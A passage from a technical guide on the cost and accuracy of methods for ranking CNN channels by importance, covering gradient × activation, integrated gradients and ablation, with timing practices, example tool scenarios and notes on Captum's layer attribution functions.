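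| VGG-16 | CPU | 16 | 2,564.7 ms | 160 ms |
| VGG-16 | GPU | 16 | 68.3 ms | 4.3 ms |

The GPU was 47 times as fast for AlexNet and 38 times as fast for VGG-16, and larger batches made it even faster. One full round of ablations on the bird photographs, about 25 million passes through VGG-16, would have taken around 30 hours on that GPU. The same round with 50 photographs would have taken 15 minutes. Exhaustive ablation was therefore too slow for repeated pruning at the time, but practical for a single ranking.

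In the same study, optimal brain damage, the second-order pruning score, took 30 times as long as gradient × activation to score the channels. The whole pruning procedure took only three times as long, because most of the work was retraining. Molchanov and colleagues add that a different implementation of optimal brain damage might be only 50% slower.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent timings for pixel-attribution methods on transformer-based image classifiers. On one GPU, Grad-CAM took 0.014 seconds per image and IG took 0.251. MDA, which searches for the best order in which to remove patches of each image, took 13.6 seconds on a network that divides the image into 196 patches. On a network with 49 patches, MDA took 1.8 seconds, while IG's time fell only to 0.157. Removing patches one by one is slow when there are many of them, and the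 same should hold for channels.

### How to time a comparison

1. Run every method on the same machine, with the same images, numerical precision and library versions.
2. Batch every method equally well. Images, steps and ablated channels should all share batches, up to the same memory limit.
3. Run each method a few times before starting the clock, because the first runs load code and reserve memory.
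4. On a GPU, wait for all the work to finish before reading the clock. The program hands work to the GPU and moves on, so a careless timer measures only how long the handover took.
5. Repeat each measurement at least 20 times and report the median and the range. A single interruption can distort a mean.
6. Report GPU and CPU times separately, along with peak memory.
7. Report set-up costs separately from the time per target.

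Set-up time can change which method is fastest overall. Schinagl and colleagues train a second network, called AHA, to produce heatmaps for a given classifier. Once trained, AHA takes 0.016 seconds per image, but it must be retrained for every new classifier. If training took ten hours (an invented figure), AHA would have to process about 153,000 images before it saved time over IG.

### Shortlist by gradient, then ablate

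A tool can combine a gradient score with ablation. It can score all 2,048 channels with gradient × activation, then ablate only the top 100. This takes 150 + 100 × 50, or 5,150 units, which is about a twentieth of what exhaustive ablation takes and less than 50-step IG. The tool then ranks those 100 channels by their measured ablation effects, so errors in their gradient order don't affect the final ranking.

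An important channel may miss the shortlist because it is saturated. Averaging over 50 images reduces this risk, because a channel that saturates on 40 of them can still get a score from the other ten, although the average will be too low. Adding the top 100 channels by five-step IG to the shortlist reduces the risk further. This takes 750 units for the scores and at most 5,000 for the extra ablations.

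Ablating a random sample of the rejected channels is a weak check. If a tester ablates 100 of the 1,948 rejected channels and finds no important ones, up to about 57 of the rejected channels could still be important, at 95% confidence. A tool that shows 16 channels could therefore be missing all of the true top 16. A better check is to ablate every channel in the layer, one at a time, for perhaps 20 targets during development and see how far down the gradient ranking the true top 16 fall. A shortlist of 100 is reasonable if the lowest of them is usually around rank 70, but the layer needs another score if some are at rank 900. Each layer needs its own check because the accuracy of gradient × activation varied considerably between the layers of VGG-16.

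Even if IG puts a redundant pair of channels on the shortlist, the ablation stage will move both to the bottom, so finding redundant channels requires ablating pairs. For 50 images, ablating the 120 pairs among 16 channels takes 6,000 units, but ablating the 4,950 pairs among 100 channels takes 247,500, more than twice as many as ablating every channel in the layer once.

### Plotting quality against time

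A plot of ranking quality against run time, with a separate point for each number of steps, shows how the settings compare. A setting is not worth choosing if another is faster and ranks neurons at least as well, or is equally fast and ranks them better.

The timings and scores from Schinagl and colleagues offer an example, although they concern pixels rather than neurons. On one of their measures, a heatmap scores well if the class probability falls quickly when the highlighted pixels are removed and rises quickly when they are added to a blank image. Only three of the ten settings they compare on the network with 196 patches are not beaten on both speed and score by another setting: LeGrad, a gradient method for transformers (0.006 seconds, score 0.400), AHA (0.016 seconds, 0.473) and AHA with three extra optimisation steps per image (0.547 seconds, 0.527). IG is slower than LeGrad and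 AHA and scores lower than both. MDA is the slowest setting and still scores lower than plain AHA.

But AHA's training directly optimises this measure, so its high score is expected. A method called TIS gets the best result on another measure, the average drop in the class probability when the heatmap masks the image. TIS takes 1.167 seconds and would stay on a plot that used this second measure, although refined AHA eliminates it on the first. A plot for neurons should likewise use the quality measure that matters for the tool.

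The next table applies the same procedure to neurons. All its quality figures are invented, and the times assume 0.2 milliseconds per unit. The first quality column is the overlap between a setting's top 16 channels and the top 16 found by ablating channels one at a time on other images. The second is how much the target falls when all 16 of the setting's channels are removed together, as a share of the largest fall that a long search could find.

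| Setting | Time per target | Top-16 overlap | Joint fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.03 s | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| IG, 5 steps | 0.15 s | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| IG, 20 steps | 0.6 s | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| IG, 50 steps | 1.5 s | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| IG, 200 steps | 6.0 s | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Shortlist of 100, then ablation | 1.0 s | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Exhaustive ablation | 20.5 s | 0.94 | 0.81 |

For single ablations, gradient × activation is faster and better than every version of IG, so the options are gradient × activation, the shortlist and exhaustive ablation. For joint removal, both ablation settings and IG with 200 steps can be ruled out. The choice among the remaining settings depends on how much time a tool has for each target.

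### Three tools

In an interactive viewer, a user picks a class and expects to see its 16 most important channels within 0.2 seconds. The user can switch off one channel at a time, so overlap is the relevant column. Only gradient × activation and five-step IG are fast enough, and gradient × activation has the better overlap. The viewer can show that ranking immediately, ablate the top 100 channels in the background, and update the list with the measured effects a second later.

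If the viewer explains a single photograph instead of a class, all the counts are 50 times smaller. Exhaustive ablation needs 2,048 units, or about 0.4 seconds, and the shortlist needs 103 units, or 0.02 seconds, so the viewer could show ablation effects from the start. These times need measuring, because batches this small may run at less than full speed.

**An overnight circuit builder** has eight hours to build trees for 100 classes, with 150 target neurons per class. That makes 15,000 targets and leaves 1.9 seconds for each. The builder keeps 16 neurons per target and presents them as jointly responsible, so joint removal is the better measure. Exhaustive ablation would take three and a half days. IG would take 6.25 hours with 50 steps, or 2.5 hours with 20 steps and 0.01 lower quality. Here 20 steps is the better choice, because the builder can score every target on three separate sets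 of images in 7.5 hours and keep only the links that appear each time.

The calculation changes if the targets share images. For 30 targets in a layer that share the same 50 photographs, exhaustive ablation takes 20.5 seconds in total. IG takes 30.5 seconds with 50 steps and 12.2 seconds with 20 steps.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a skin-cancer classifier relies on five channels that respond to rulers in the photographs. The auditor already knows which channels to test, so no ranking is needed, and a gradient score would only add error. Removing each channel separately on 1,000 images takes 5,000 units, or one second. Removing every combination of the five, with three different replacement values, takes 93,000 units, or less than 20 seconds. These run times don't depend on the width of the layer.

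### Hidden layers in Captum

Captum sorts its methods by what they explain, and the names are easy to confuse. According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, layer attribution evaluates the contribution of each neuron in a layer, which is what a ranking needs. The functions in Captum's *Neuron Attribution* trace one chosen neuron back to the network's input. For example, Layer Conductance gives the total conductance of every neuron in a layer, while Neuron Conductance divides one neuron's total among the input pixels.

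The Captum reference lists layer versions of most of the scores covered here: activation, gradient × activation, IG, conductance, internal influence, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP, LRP and ablation. Captum's DeepLIFT supports only the Rescale rule, so it can't reproduce the default DeepLIFT that did best in the test by Shrikumar and colleagues. The reference lists a version of guided backpropagation for single neurons but none for layers.

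Several settings affect the ranking or the run time:

- Gradient × activation accepts a list of layers and scores them all in one call, while conductance and internal influence take one layer at a time. Switching off the multiplication by the activation gives the plain gradient.
- Each function can score either the input or the output of a layer, so a user can match the point of ablation.
- The default reference for conductance is an input of zeros. If the network expects colours with the dataset's average subtracted, that is a greyish picture, not a black one.
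- Conductance can report how far the scores are from adding up to the change in the output. A small gap does not guarantee a correct ranking.
- Ablation needs a mask that groups the positions of each channel. Without one, the program removes single cells, and a layer of 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 takes 100,352 runs per image instead of 2,048.

To score neurons for a later neuron instead of a class, a user can pass Captum a modified network that stops at the later neuron and returns one number per image, such as the sum of that neuron's map. The user can also save time by passing only the part of the network after the scored layer, with the stored activations as its input. Captum's ordinary IG for inputs then computes IG for the neurons, starting from zero activations and running only that part of the network.
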